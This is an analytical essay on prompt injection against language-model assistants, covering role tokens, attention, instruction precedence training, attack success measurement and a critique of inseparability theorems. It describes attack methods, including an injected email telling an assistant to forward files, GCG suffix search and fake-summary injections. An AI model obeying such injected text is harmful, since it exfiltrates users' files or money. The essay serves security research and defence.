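# Shared Token Streams and the Brittleness of Trained Instruction Precedence in Language Models

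## How a language model receives instructions and data

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of every possible next piece of text. Companies turn these models into assistants by building an application that collects what a user types, fetches emails and web pages, passes all of it to the model, and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. The model's input therefore mixes text from several parties. The company that deploys the assistant writes the system prompt, which contains standing instructions. The user writes requests, and strangers write the emails and web pages.

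Developers train models to rank the sources of text in their input. This ranking, called instruction precedence, determines which source a model should follow when sources conflict, with pure data at the bottom. A prompt injection is text in a low-ranked source that gets the model to act on it as if it came from a higher-ranked one. Prompt injections still succeed against models with this training. One explanation is that every source reaches the model in the same token stream, a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words).

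Suppose a language model works as an office assistant with access to a user's mailbox and a folder of files. The user asks it to summarize the latest email, which is from a supplier and mostly about a delivery date. One sentence near the end is an instruction for any AI assistant to forward the user's files to an outside address. A good summary may well mention that instruction, but if the assistant forwards the files, the injection has succeeded.

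### From separate messages to one token stream

Inside the application, text from different sources is still separate. Each message is a record with several fields, one of which holds the role of whoever produced it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, lists five roles (system, developer, user, assistant and tool) and specifies that the application sets this field, never the model. The email is in a record with the role "tool", and nothing its author writes can change that role.

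A chat template, which is a set of formatting rules, turns the records into the single sequence that the model takes as input. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), which documents a Japanese language model, describes how a developer must choose how to represent the speaker, which prefixes to use, and how to separate messages. Developers make these choices differently, so each model family writes the same role with its own sequence of special tokens. For this reason, *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a study that moves identical text between roles, lists the opening and closing tags for each model.

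*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines special tokens as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structural meaning and no linguistic content. A role token is a special token that marks where a source's text begins or ends. OpenAI documents a template called harmony for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Each message in harmony consists of an opening marker, a short header that gives the role in ordinary text, a second marker, the content, and a closing marker. In this template, the office assistant's input contains the system and developer messages, the user's request, the assistant's call to the mail tool, and a tool message with the email inside, in that order. The input ends with an opening marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there.

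A tokeniser then replaces each token with its index in a fixed vocabulary. Harmony's opening marker has the index 200006. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), if the supplier types the characters of that marker in the email, modern templates split them into several ordinary tokens and never produce the reserved one. Without this precaution, a stranger could write whole fake user messages into the stream, much as an attacker in a classical SQL injection types database commands into a web form. The genuine markers therefore reliably show where each message starts, as long as the application tokenises content this way. The index of a word between the markers doesn't show which message it came from, so "Forward" has the same index in the supplier's email as in a request from the user.

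Some templates record less than harmony does. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) describes an agent for images and text whose template wraps tool results in tags and places them inside user messages. In that format, the email's outer role would be "user", and only the inner tags would mark it as a tool's output. The *Model Spec* also allows the user role to serve as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". User messages can also include pasted text that someone else wrote. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article on productivity with a postscript containing instructions to search the user's mail and forward any matches. The role field reads "user" because the user sent the message, although someone else wrote the postscript.

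### What the model computes from the stream

The model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which has one row for each entry in the vocabulary. The row is a vector of thousands of numbers, called the token's embedding. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), which proposes changing this step, notes that a conventional model uses the same embedding for a token wherever it occurs. The embedding therefore contains no information about whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data. Role tokens have their own embeddings, which mark the boundary in the input but don't change the embeddings of the words next to it.

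Next the model encodes the order of the tokens. Some designs add a position vector to each embedding. Many current ones instead rotate the vectors that a later step compares, by an angle that grows with the token's place in the stream. Both methods encode only the token's place, which cannot identify its source. The command to forward files might start at token 812 in this conversation, and the user's own request might start there in another. Position does make it possible to work out which marker came last before a given word.

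That work falls to attention, the operation through which information moves between tokens. The model is a stack of layers. In each layer it computes three vectors at every position i: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It compares the query at position i with the key at every position j up to and including i, and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√n) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√n)

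Here n is the length of the key vectors, and the sum runs over the same positions. The layer then adds up the values vⱼ, weighted by these weights, and combines the total with the vector at position i. A small network then transforms the vector at each position. Real models run many such comparisons in parallel. The vector at a position after a given layer is called its hidden state.

Attention can add information about a word's source to its hidden state. When the model processes a word of the email, the word's query may match the key of the role name in that message's header, and information about the role then flows into the word's hidden state. Edelman and colleagues note that a transformer with two layers could do this reliably by retrieving the role name right after the most recent genuine marker. But the architecture does not guarantee that training will find this solution, and attention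 can also draw on other evidence, such as whether a sentence is phrased like a user's request. Any information about the source in a hidden state is a learned pattern that researchers have to estimate. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, train a simple classifier at each layer that takes a token's hidden state and returns a probability for each of five roles.

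At the position where the answer begins, the weighted sums run over the system prompt, the request and the email together, because the model could not summarise the email without drawing on it.

The model uses the last hidden state at that position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The application picks a token, appends it to the stream and runs the model again. The continuation could be a summary or a tool call that forwards the files. In harmony, a tool call is also text in the stream, made up of a recipient, arguments and a closing marker. At the closing marker, the application stops generating and executes the call. The call's tokens are the same whether the user's request or the supplier's sentence made them probable, so the call doesn't show which text prompted it.

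### The usual order, and how models learn it

Zverev and colleagues credit Wallace and colleagues (2024) with the idea of an instruction hierarchy, which gives some inputs priority over others. In its common form, the system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks tool output. OpenAI's *Model Spec* has more levels. Root rules, which come only from the document and its associated policies, rank highest, followed by system messages from OpenAI, developer messages (what most people call the system prompt), user messages, and guidelines that context alone can override. Tool outputs, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority. The harmony documentation, however, ranks the assistant above tools. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the *Model Spec*'s order in the updates of December 2025 and August 2026.

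"No authority" is a default that a user can override. Under the *Model Spec*, for instance, a coding assistant should act on the instructions in a project's README file, because someone who asks for a new feature normally wants that. The spec's guidance is to ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and check with the user where a mistake could be serious. If the user of the office assistant had written "send the supplier whatever they ask for", a request in the email for a particular drawing would be a legitimate instruction. The same tokens can therefore be a legitimate instruction in one conversation and an attack in another, and a label on the tokens cannot by itself settle which they are. Zverev and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only applications such as an email client, where the contents of emails always count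 as data and the software can label them in advance.

After pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to continue text from the web and elsewhere, the model has no such ranking. Developers train it in afterwards. They assemble conversations in the chat template in which sources conflict, and pair each with the response they want (here, a summary and no forwarding). Training adjusts the model's weights to lower −log p(desired response | token stream), which makes that response more probable. Reinforcement learning scores responses that the model itself produces and raises the probability of those that score well. Developers may also add known attacks to the training data. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the premise behind this as the expectation that a diverse set of attacks will generalise to unseen ones. All of these methods change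 weights in the same network without adding a component that checks the application's role field before a tool call goes out. The claim that trained precedence is brittle starts from the absence of such a component.

### Attacks and how researchers count them

In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types something meant to override the system prompt. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text in material that the application will fetch, as the supplier does, and the user is the victim. Jailbreaks overlap with direct injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to extract content that the model's designers ruled out, sometimes by imitating a higher-ranked source.

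Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the injected text asks. The rate means little without the number of attempts and the attacker's level of access. Ye and colleagues hid a fake user command in a web page that an agent had to summarise. They ran 100 attacks, without access to the model's weights and without revising the text after a failure, and counted a success when the agent uploaded a file of secrets to a remote server. The success rate was 26% for gpt-oss-20b and 0–2% for every other model. Even at 2%, an attacker who sends 100 emails has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent. Attempts on one model seldom are, so the true figure could be a good deal lower. A low rate can also mean that the model would have refused the task no matter who asked. Edelman and colleagues therefore measure how often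 a model does the same task when the user requests it, and divide the attack success rate by that figure.

An attack's success rate also depends on whether the attacker could respond to the defence. A fixed attack is written without regard to the defence under test, as when the supplier copies a known injection from a public list. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against that defence, as when the supplier sets up the same assistant, sends it test emails and rewrites the injected sentence until the assistant sends out the files. Nasr and colleagues argue that only adaptive attacks give a convincing measure of robustness, since computer security has long assumed an adversary who knows the system's design. They also grant the attacker ample computing power, and would not call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could break it in a day. That is the right standard for a claim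 that a defence is secure. An operator who wants to know how often ordinary spam will hijack an assistant also needs to know how much effort and computing power the attack takes.

Attackers differ in how much access they have to a model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters, can observe its hidden states and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. Anyone can have this access to a model whose parameters are downloadable. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs, which in some settings include token probabilities and in others only the generated text. Some attackers may have even less access, such as a supplier who emails a stranger's assistant and may not see the reply.

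Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs white-box access to the target model. The attacker chooses a desired output, such as the opening words of a compliant reply, and attaches a short run of tokens to the injected text. The search uses gradients to estimate which substitute tokens at each position would make that output more probable. It then tries a batch of substitutions on the model, keeps the best one and repeats. Nasr and colleagues estimate that optimising a 20-token suffix takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. A reinforcement-learning attacker doesn't need the target model's gradients. A second language model proposes injections, a scoring function rates the target model's response to each, and training adjusts the second model's weights to make high-scoring proposals more likely. Nasr and colleagues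 find gradient methods unreliable against language models, because text is discrete and a small change of wording can change the output unpredictably. They generally recommend attacks that search over text directly.

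## The argument from the shared channel

Nothing in a standard model checks the application's role field, so precedence depends on what the weights have learned. Security writers have built a case against trained precedence on this basis, in pieces, over about four years, and most of them state only part of it. The whole argument has four premises:

1. Instructions and data reach the model as one token stream, and the same weights process all of it.
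2. The model therefore has to infer from learned cues which tokens carry authority.
3. What it learns is a soft preference: a graded tendency to follow the higher-ranked source, as opposed to a rule that holds for every input.
4. An attacker who writes part of the input can search for text that outweighs this preference.

Proponents conclude that an attacker can always overcome trained precedence and that the remedy is separation rather than more training.

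Premise 1 describes the standard design. Premise 2 is a stronger claim than it may seem, because harmony's reserved markers do put reliable information about sources into the stream, but the model has no fixed procedure for using it.

Some notation helps with premises 3 and 4. Let x be the text of the supplier's email in the office-assistant example, and let

s(x) = log [ p(model follows the injection | x) / p(model ignores it | x) ]

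for a given system prompt and user request. Training pushes s(x) well below zero for emails like those in the training data. Premise 4 is that the supplier can find some x for which s(x) rises above zero. This doesn't follow from premise 3. If training pushed s(x) below −20 for every text that fits in an email, the preference would still be graded, but the odds of a successful injection would be under one in 400 million, whatever the supplier wrote. Conclusion A therefore depends on two facts about real models: that texts with a high s(x) exist, and that attackers can afford to find them. The word "always" extends the claim to models that nobody has trained yet. Conclusion B also needs a form of separation that stops injections and leaves the assistant useful.

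### From joined strings to telephone lines

The comparison with older software attacks dates from the first use of the name "prompt injection". Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) records that the company privately reported the weakness to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Ten days later, a Twitter user asked whether services built on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, were vulnerable to an equivalent of SQL injection. Simon Willison, a software developer, credits that post with the first use of the term, four months before he proposed it himself.

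At the time, developers built prompts by joining strings. A translation service, for instance, sent GPT-3 a fixed request to translate, followed by the user's text. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, discussed examples by Riley Goodside in which the user's text made the model drop the translation, even when the fixed text included a warning about such tricks. Willison wanted an interface with two parameters, one for instructions and one for data, which the model would treat differently. A reader pointed out that a GPT-3 model for editing text already had separate fields for instruction and input, and that injections in the input field still worked, so separate fields are evidently not enough. In April 2023 Willison added that his proposal looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture.

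Premises 3 and 4 appear in a follow-up from the same week, *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022). It argues that a defence that works in 99% of cases will eventually fail. A 1% failure rate may be tolerable when inputs arrive at random, but attackers look for the inputs that get past the defence, and anyone who can write a sentence can look for them. A new version of the model may also interpret prompts differently, so developers have to start their testing again. Conclusion B began here as Willison's hope that model providers would separate instructions from user input, and he asked for formal research showing that such a separation could work.

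*Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection* (Willison, 2023) gives the clearest early statement of premise 1. A course made with OpenAI had taught developers to put delimiters, a row of punctuation marks, around untrusted text. Willison observed that the model's input is "literally a list of integers" in which delimiters and everything else end up side by side. He then defeated the defence with a text that contained no delimiters, so removing them from user input would not have stopped it. The text supplied a finished summary, as though the model had already done its task, then made a new request.

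These demonstrations used GPT-3 and the ChatGPT of early 2023, which predate the instruction hierarchy that Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. The demonstrations show how easily an injection works on a model with little or no training in precedence, but not whether such training holds up under attack. Later retellings tend to omit this limit.

*LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, compares the weakness to one in the telephone network of the 1960s. Callers could make free calls by playing a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone, because the tone was one of the signals that controlled the telephone switch, and these signals travelled along the same line as voices. AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but callers could still send control signals. Signaling System 7, which became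 a standard in the 1980s, fixed the problem by moving the commands to a separate channel, so the switch no longer took commands from the voice line.

Engineers call the old arrangement in-band signalling. Readers applied it to language models before Schneier did, in the comments under Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022). One of them, Jon Cefalu of Preamble, was promoting the phrase "Harvard Architecture Language Model", after computers that keep programs and data in separate memories. CERT.at (2025), the Austrian computer emergency response team, has also used the telephone story.

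Schneier adds a reason why language models can't simply copy the telephone network's solution. A switch can connect a call without using anything the callers say, but a language model is useful because the data changes what it does. The assistant has to use the supplier's email to summarise it. Schneier on Security describes this as models modifying themselves. In ordinary use only the hidden states change, not the weights, but the argument still holds. Schneier therefore accepts that the shared channel is the problem but doubts that language models can yet separate the two paths. He expects piecemeal defences and limits on access, at least until a researcher works out how to do so.

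Schneier's later co-written essays make the architectural claim more strongly. In *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, October 2025), Schneier and Barath Raghavan credit Willison with seeing that the problem is architectural, and note that no mechanism marks a token's privileges. The credit is slightly generous, since Willison's original post left open whether GPT-3 could support separate parameters. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) goes further, stating that a malicious instruction in a document "is processed with the same authority as a system command".

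That last claim is too strong. Premise 1 is that the same weights process every token, which doesn't imply that every token has equal authority. If injected commands had the same authority as genuine ones, models would obey them about as often. Yet the injections that Ye and colleagues tested rarely succeeded on any model except gpt-oss-20b. Those attacks were fixed, so a determined search might find ones that succeed more often. The low rates are still hard to reconcile with equal authority, and they fit premise 3, that models have a preference attackers must overcome.

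### What databases and processors enforce

SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose a website builds a query by joining a fixed command to the username that a visitor types. A visitor who includes a quotation mark in the right place can end the username early, and the database then interprets the rest of the typed text as commands. A parameterised query prevents this. Willison gives a simple one:

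`select * from users where username = ?`

The database parses this text first, fixing its structure as a search with one blank. The username arrives separately and can only fill the blank. If a visitor types a command to delete the table, the database searches for a user whose name is that command.

Some database drivers do put the query and the username into one string, but first escape any character that could end the username early. This works if the driver and the database follow the same grammar, because SQL has exact rules for where a value ends. Sharing a string is therefore not enough to make a system insecure. A language model has no such rules for deciding which words are commands. Willison quotes a programmer known as glyph, who says that defences against SQL injection correct syntax errors, and that prompts have no formal syntax to correct. The argument therefore relies heavily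 on premise 2, and the shared stream matters because the model has to interpret it using learned cues.

Processors enforce a similar separation in memory. In a buffer overflow, a program copies more input than it has room for, and the excess spills into neighbouring memory. An attacker may then get the processor to run that excess as code. Operating systems therefore assign permissions to each page of memory. When the processor fetches an instruction, it checks the page's permissions and halts the program if the page is for data only. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, stress that processors don't guess from the bytes whether something is code. This is enforced separation, meaning a barrier that holds regardless of what the text says because a mechanism other than learned judgment imposes it.

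Attackers got around even this barrier by stringing together fragments of code already in memory, using the overflow only to choose their order. Their data never ran as code, but it still controlled what the program did. Similarly, an office assistant with a perfect barrier between instructions and data could still be misled by a supplier who lies about a delivery date or a bank account. That would be fraud rather than prompt injection, and separating instructions from data can't prevent it.

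The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has moved from a cautious version of the argument to a firmer one. In August 2023, its technical director for platforms research, who publishes as David C, wrote in *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* that research suggested a language model "inherently cannot distinguish" an instruction from the data that accompanies it, and that prompt injection might be an inherent issue with the technology. In the article's example, an attacker sends a bank customer a payment request with an injection in the reference field. When the customer later asks the bank's assistant about the month's spending, the assistant goes through the transactions, reads the injection and sends money to the attacker.

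In December 2025, David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix like the one for SQL. Prompt injection may never have such a fix, on this account, because language models don't separate instructions from data. David C grants that the two attacks look alike. A job applicant who hides a command in a CV seems to have turned data into an instruction, just as in SQL. But a database engine carries out instructions, whereas it stores data or uses it in a query, and parameterised queries enforce this existing distinction. In a language model, "there is only ever 'next token'". Detecting injections, training models to prioritise instructions and marking the data are all attempts to overlay the distinction on a system that lacks it.

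"May never" is weaker than conclusion A, and the NCSC's advice also differs from what Willison first wanted. David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Developers should assume that this will sometimes happen and limit what the program can do, with safeguards that don't rely on a language model. David C also endorses lowering the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The office assistant could then summarise the supplier's email but couldn't send out any files while handling it. The drawback is that it also couldn't carry out a user's genuine request to send whatever the supplier asks for, unless the developer added another way to approve it.

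David C also advises operators to log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an injection. These logs can reveal the search described in premise 4 if the attacker runs it on the live system, but not if the attacker practises on a private copy.

Bhattarai and Vu put the barrier where the NCSC does. The model proposes an action, and an ordinary program with fixed rules allows or denies it. An injection may still lead the model to suggest something bad, but it can't cause a forbidden action. Bhattarai and Vu also argue formally for conclusion A, claiming only that training alone can't guarantee separation against an attacker who chooses the input. They accept that training may reduce attacks and that many deployments may never suffer one.

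"Separation" in conclusion B can therefore mean a barrier around the model or a change inside it. A barrier limits the damage but leaves the model's preference as brittle as before, so only a change inside the model can test whether the shared channel makes that preference brittle.

### Three senses of "one channel"

A designer who wants to separate instructions from data inside the model has to decide what to separate. Writers on prompt injection use "one channel" to mean any of three properties of a language model, often without distinguishing them.

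With a shared vocabulary, anyone can write the same tokens. The delimiters in the course that Willison criticised were ordinary punctuation, so a user could type them and appear to close the block of untrusted text. AT&T had the same problem with its signalling tone, which callers could produce themselves. Reserved role tokens prevent users from forging the markers if the application splits any imitation into ordinary tokens. Bhattarai and Vu write that role markers are tokens an attacker can include, which is true of plain-text markers but not of harmony's reserved ones when the application does this. Anyone can still write the words between the markers, which were all that Willison's fake summary needed.

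In a shared representation, a token has the same vector whatever its source, so "Forward" has the same one in the supplier's email and in the user's request. A designer can give tokens from data a different vector if the application knows which tokens those are. Zverev and colleagues hypothesise that a model needs such an explicit signal from the first layer onward to keep instructions and data apart.

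With shared computation, all tokens feed the same hidden states. When a model summarizes an email, details such as a delivery date have to pass from the email into the summary, and a sentence injected into the email can influence the output by the same route. A designer might restrict such routes but can't remove them all, because the summary depends on them.

Schneier doubts that anyone can separate the data and control paths, because data has to affect what the model does. This objection applies only to shared computation, so it doesn't count against reserved markers or distinct vectors. But even if those methods succeed, they don't answer the objection, because differently marked tokens are still combined in the same hidden states.

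### What "root cause" has to mean

Zverev and colleagues report that earlier work identified the lack of separation between instructions and data as the "root cause" of successful prompt injections. In a weak sense this is obvious, because an assistant that never received outside text would never suffer an indirect injection. To be worth testing, the claim has to specify what sharing a channel means and predict that the brittleness should disappear when that sharing is removed, even though the model still uses outside text and its training is held fixed.

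The experiment needs two copies of the same pretrained model. One keeps the standard design, and in the other, researchers remove the shared representation, for instance by giving data tokens their own vectors. Both are trained on the same conversations with the same target responses. If only the modified copy were also trained on known attacks, researchers couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the new design or the extra examples.

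Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned each version by the same procedure on about 51,800 ordinary instruction examples and left out adversarial training, so that any difference would reflect the architecture. They also gave the standard version special tokens around its instructions and data, along with a prompt explaining which was which. This made the comparison fairer by giving that version some information about sources. In any experiment that starts from an existing model, however, pretraining took place with shared embeddings, so a poor result could mean that fine-tuning was too short for the model to learn to use the new vectors.

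Brittleness appears when an attacker searches for injections that work, so the test needs an adaptive attacker who designs injections against each copy separately, with the same access and the same number of tries. Let S(b) be the attack success rate after a search of b queries. If the shared representation is the root cause, S(b) should climb with b for the standard copy and stay near zero for the modified one, even at large b. If the modified copy's curve instead starts lower and then climbs to the same height, separation has made attacks require more queries, which is useful to an operator, but it has not removed the brittleness. The modified copy must also still do its tasks, because a model that ignored every email would resist every injection in them.

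If distinct vectors fail, a defender of the argument could blame the computation that is still shared. That is a reasonable hypothesis, and a deeper change to the architecture could test it. But any model that summarises an email has some shared computation, so no result could refute a theory that always blames the remaining sharing. Defenders need to specify in advance which kind of sharing they mean and how much of it must be removed.

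The reverse experiment keeps the shared channel and changes the training. If a new training method made a standard model withstand adaptive attacks, the shared channel could not be the root cause, even if separation also worked. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, January 2026), Schneier and Raghavan acknowledge that researchers don't know how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from poor training, or whether a model that processes trusted commands and untrusted inputs in the same channel could ever be immune.

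## Whether trained precedence can always be overcome

Whether an attacker can find text that outweighs a model's soft preference for ignoring injections (premise 4) depends on how strong that preference is against an ordinary injection and how much the attacker's wording can weaken it.

### A margin of 6

Suppose the office assistant has only two possible outputs after processing the supplier's email x: a summary, or a tool call that forwards the files. The score s(x) is the log odds of forwarding. Softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, then gives

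p(forward | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x)))

Suppose the margin in favour of the summary is 6, so that s(x) = −6. The probability of forwarding the files is then 1/(1 + e⁶), or about 0.25%. If the application samples outputs according to their probabilities, it forwards the files about once in 400 runs. Over 1,000 independent samples, the chance that it forwards them at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.0025)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 92%.

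Without searching for anything, the supplier can send the same email to 1,000 users of the same assistant and will probably get somebody's files. The odds fall exponentially as the margin grows, so with a margin of 20, the chance over 1,000 samples is about two in a million.

Now suppose the application uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. An output with a probability of 0.25% then never appears, however many copies of the email the supplier sends. The supplier has to find a text that raises s(x) above zero. Suppose also that no text that fits in an email can raise s(x) by more than 4. The best possible email then brings s(x) to −2, where forwarding has a probability of about 12%, and the assistant still writes the summary. GCG and any other search would fail against this model because no successful email exists. The preference is still soft, however, because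 the same email would succeed about one time in eight if the operator switched to sampling.

Real tool calls are many tokens long, and under greedy decoding the attacker's continuation has to rank first at every token. This complicates the arithmetic but doesn't change the argument. For a fixed system prompt and request, the set of possible emails is finite, so s(x) has a maximum. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per email, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible emails, too many to find the maximum by trying them all. The maximum may be above or below zero, and we can't infer which from the preference being soft.

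### A theorem about non-zero probability

Bhattarai and Vu state their version of the argument as a theorem. They define command–data separation by three conditions: an authenticated channel must determine what counts as a command, whatever the text contains; the system must be able to check this before it executes anything; and no text classed as data may trigger an operation reserved for commands. They claim that for any system that receives everything in one token stream and tells commands from data by content alone, some attacker-written text will make the model treat an untrusted passage as a trusted instruction "with non-zero probability".

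For a model that samples its outputs, those last words make the theorem almost trivial. Softmax never returns exactly zero, so the model has some probability of forwarding the files after any email, even one containing only "thank you". This is also true of a model with a margin of 200 and of one that receives data through specially marked vectors. Because the theorem holds for all of these models, it can't explain why some models are brittle.

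The theorem would be informative under greedy decoding, but in that case it rests on a proof sketch that assumes what it should show. According to the sketch, the attacker and the classifier work in the same space of content, so any learned boundary is forgeable. But many rules over attacker-written content aren't forgeable, such as the escaping that database drivers apply to usernames. A trained network may well not have learned a rule that strict, but establishing this takes evidence from networks.

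Bhattarai and Vu's narrower claim that training alone gives no guarantee still stands. That matters to an operator who must never leak a file, but it is much weaker than the claim that an attacker can always succeed.

### The inseparability theorem

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, June 2026) gives a more elaborate proof, which aims to show that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in any model that handles instructions and data through the same representations without an enforced barrier.

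Their proof concerns a property they call semantic-faithful control. Some outputs carry authority: refusals, permission for tool calls, the routing of requests, and writes to memory. Let C(t, u) be the probabilities that a model assigns to these outputs when it receives trusted text t and untrusted text u. The model has the property if, for every t,

u ≡ u′ implies C(t, u) = C(t, u′)

where u ≡ u′ means that the two texts have the same content for the task. Pant and colleagues choose a cautious version of this relation, in which the texts differ only in encoding. One might be in plain English and the other in base64, a standard way to write data as letters and digits, or one might have a meaningless string on the end.

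This property is neither sufficient nor necessary for resistance to prompt injection. An assistant that forwards the files whenever an email requests it, whether in plain English or base64, satisfies the equation, because the property allows outputs to depend on what the untrusted text means. An assistant whose probability of forwarding rises from one in a billion to two in a billion when the supplier appends gibberish violates the equation, even though it almost never forwards the files. So even a correct proof about semantic-faithful control would need a further step to support a conclusion about prompt injection.

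#### Guessing where a token came from

The proof starts with a guessing problem. Someone draws a representation from trusted text or from untrusted text, with equal chances, and a guesser has to name the source. The lowest error rate that any guesser can achieve is

error = (1 − TV) / 2

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible values. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The guesser's error rate is 50% at a distance of 0, 5% at 0.9, 0.1% at 0.998, and zero only at 1.

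Raw embeddings of system and user text certainly overlap, since "the" has the same vector whoever writes it. Pant and colleagues measured the overlap by comparing public collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages. They took the smaller of each token's two relative frequencies and added these up, which gave 0.517 with the tokeniser of Llama 3.1 and 0.547 with that of Mistral 7B. The sum equals one minus the total variation distance between the two token distributions. If both sources are equally likely, the best guesser who sees one token in isolation is therefore wrong about 26% of the time with Llama's tokeniser and 27% with Mistral's.

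However, a language model doesn't process tokens in isolation. In a stream with reserved role tokens, anyone who can find the last genuine marker before a word can identify the word's source without error. Attention could bring that information into the hidden states, so the overlap may not persist there. The proof assumes that it does instead of deriving it.

As support, Pant and colleagues ran 300 texts from each collection through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and measured the distance between the two sets of hidden states. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, was 0.61 at the input, peaked at 0.91 at layer 8 and fell to 0.76 by layer 31. They infer that the two sets overlap substantially at every layer. But this statistic doesn't measure overlap, because two sets that don't overlap at all can have a small discrepancy if they lie close together. The two collections also differ in topic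 and style, which affect the distance as much as the writer's role does. Testing the assumption would require putting identical text under different roles and trying to tell the hidden states apart.

#### Exposure and coverage

The next part of the proof concerns attention. At the position where the model decides what to do, the weighted sum of values splits into two parts:

Σ aⱼvⱼ over trusted positions + Σ aⱼvⱼ over untrusted positions

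The weights are always positive because they come from an exponential, so some of the email's content always enters the decision. But this does not show how large the contribution is. It is true whether the email can shift s(x) by 0.001 or by 40, and the argument for brittleness depends entirely on which is closer to the truth.

Pant and colleagues try to close this gap with a proposition that almost every disturbance of the relevant hidden states changes the output probabilities. However, "almost every" refers to a continuous range of disturbances, whereas an attacker can only choose discrete tokens. A change in the probabilities also does not necessarily change which output is most probable.

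The last part of the argument is a lemma on finite coverage. Any request has an unlimited number of equivalent encodings, and training can include only finitely many, so at least one encoding, u*, is left out. Training fixes the model's behaviour on the examples it contains, but nothing in the architecture forces the model to treat u* the same way. Correct behaviour on the training set therefore doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on u*.

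The lemma is logically sound, and it applies to everything networks are trained to do. By the same reasoning, no finite set of sums can prove that a network will correctly add two numbers it hasn't seen together. Networks often generalise anyway, but not always. The lemma shows that a model's record on examples can't prove that the model is safe. The model may still be right on every encoding, and a proof from its weights may still be possible.

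#### From "cannot guarantee" to "fails"

Pant and colleagues combine these parts in the main theorem, which states that no mechanism inside the shared pipeline can guarantee semantic-faithful control. The final step of the proof goes beyond this claim about guarantees. They argue that the defence can't guarantee equal outputs for u* and its trained equivalent, then write that the equation "fails" for this pair. A corollary states that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible.

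This doesn't follow, because the assistant with a margin of 6 and a maximum shift of 4 is a counterexample. It meets the conditions of the theorem, since it receives one token stream, attends to the email, and has had only finite training. It lacks semantic-faithful control, since its probabilities change with irrelevant changes of wording. Yet under greedy decoding it never forwards the files, whatever the supplier writes. Its developers might be unable to prove this, and an auditor would be right to withhold a certificate, but the supplier would still fail. In their discussion, Pant and colleagues retreat to the defensible claim that the theorem rules out provable completeness but imperfect defences are still worth having.

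In their own experiment, Pant and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct a system prompt for a financial service with strict rules on refusal, then tried five known injection techniques under greedy decoding. Both models refused all five. The wording and length of the replies changed, which Pant and colleagues count as evidence of exposure, though they grant that the decision to refuse stayed the same. Five fixed attacks on two small models are weak evidence about robustness either way, and an adaptive attacker might have done better.

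The paper's stronger evidence is the set of suffixes that Zou and colleagues found with GCG in 2023. They turned refusals into compliance on several aligned models, although the suffixes made no sense to humans. The search showed that text could overcome the training of those models. Pant and colleagues also cite abliteration, which removes a model's tendency to refuse by editing its weights, but a supplier who sends an email can't edit the model's weights.

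#### The exception for ASIDE

The theorem exempts designs that enforce separation, and Pant and colleagues name ASIDE, which gives data tokens different vectors from instruction tokens, as an early example. But their proof doesn't support exempting ASIDE, because the exposure result and the coverage lemma both apply to it unchanged. Distinct vectors do bring the guessing error to zero at the input, but ordinary attention then carries the email's content to the position where the model decides, exactly as before. The model also still has to learn from a finite set of examples how to treat the new vectors.

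If those two results are enough to make injection unavoidable, it is unavoidable in ASIDE too. If the theorem rests on the guessing error instead, it depends on whether sources overlap in the hidden states, and a conventional model with reserved role tokens might in principle also be exempt. Pant and colleagues describe the exempt class as having a tag that survives every layer and that attention can't modify. ASIDE changes the vectors at the start, but nothing in the later layers preserves the difference. Their exemption is best read as a prediction about ASIDE that still needs testing.

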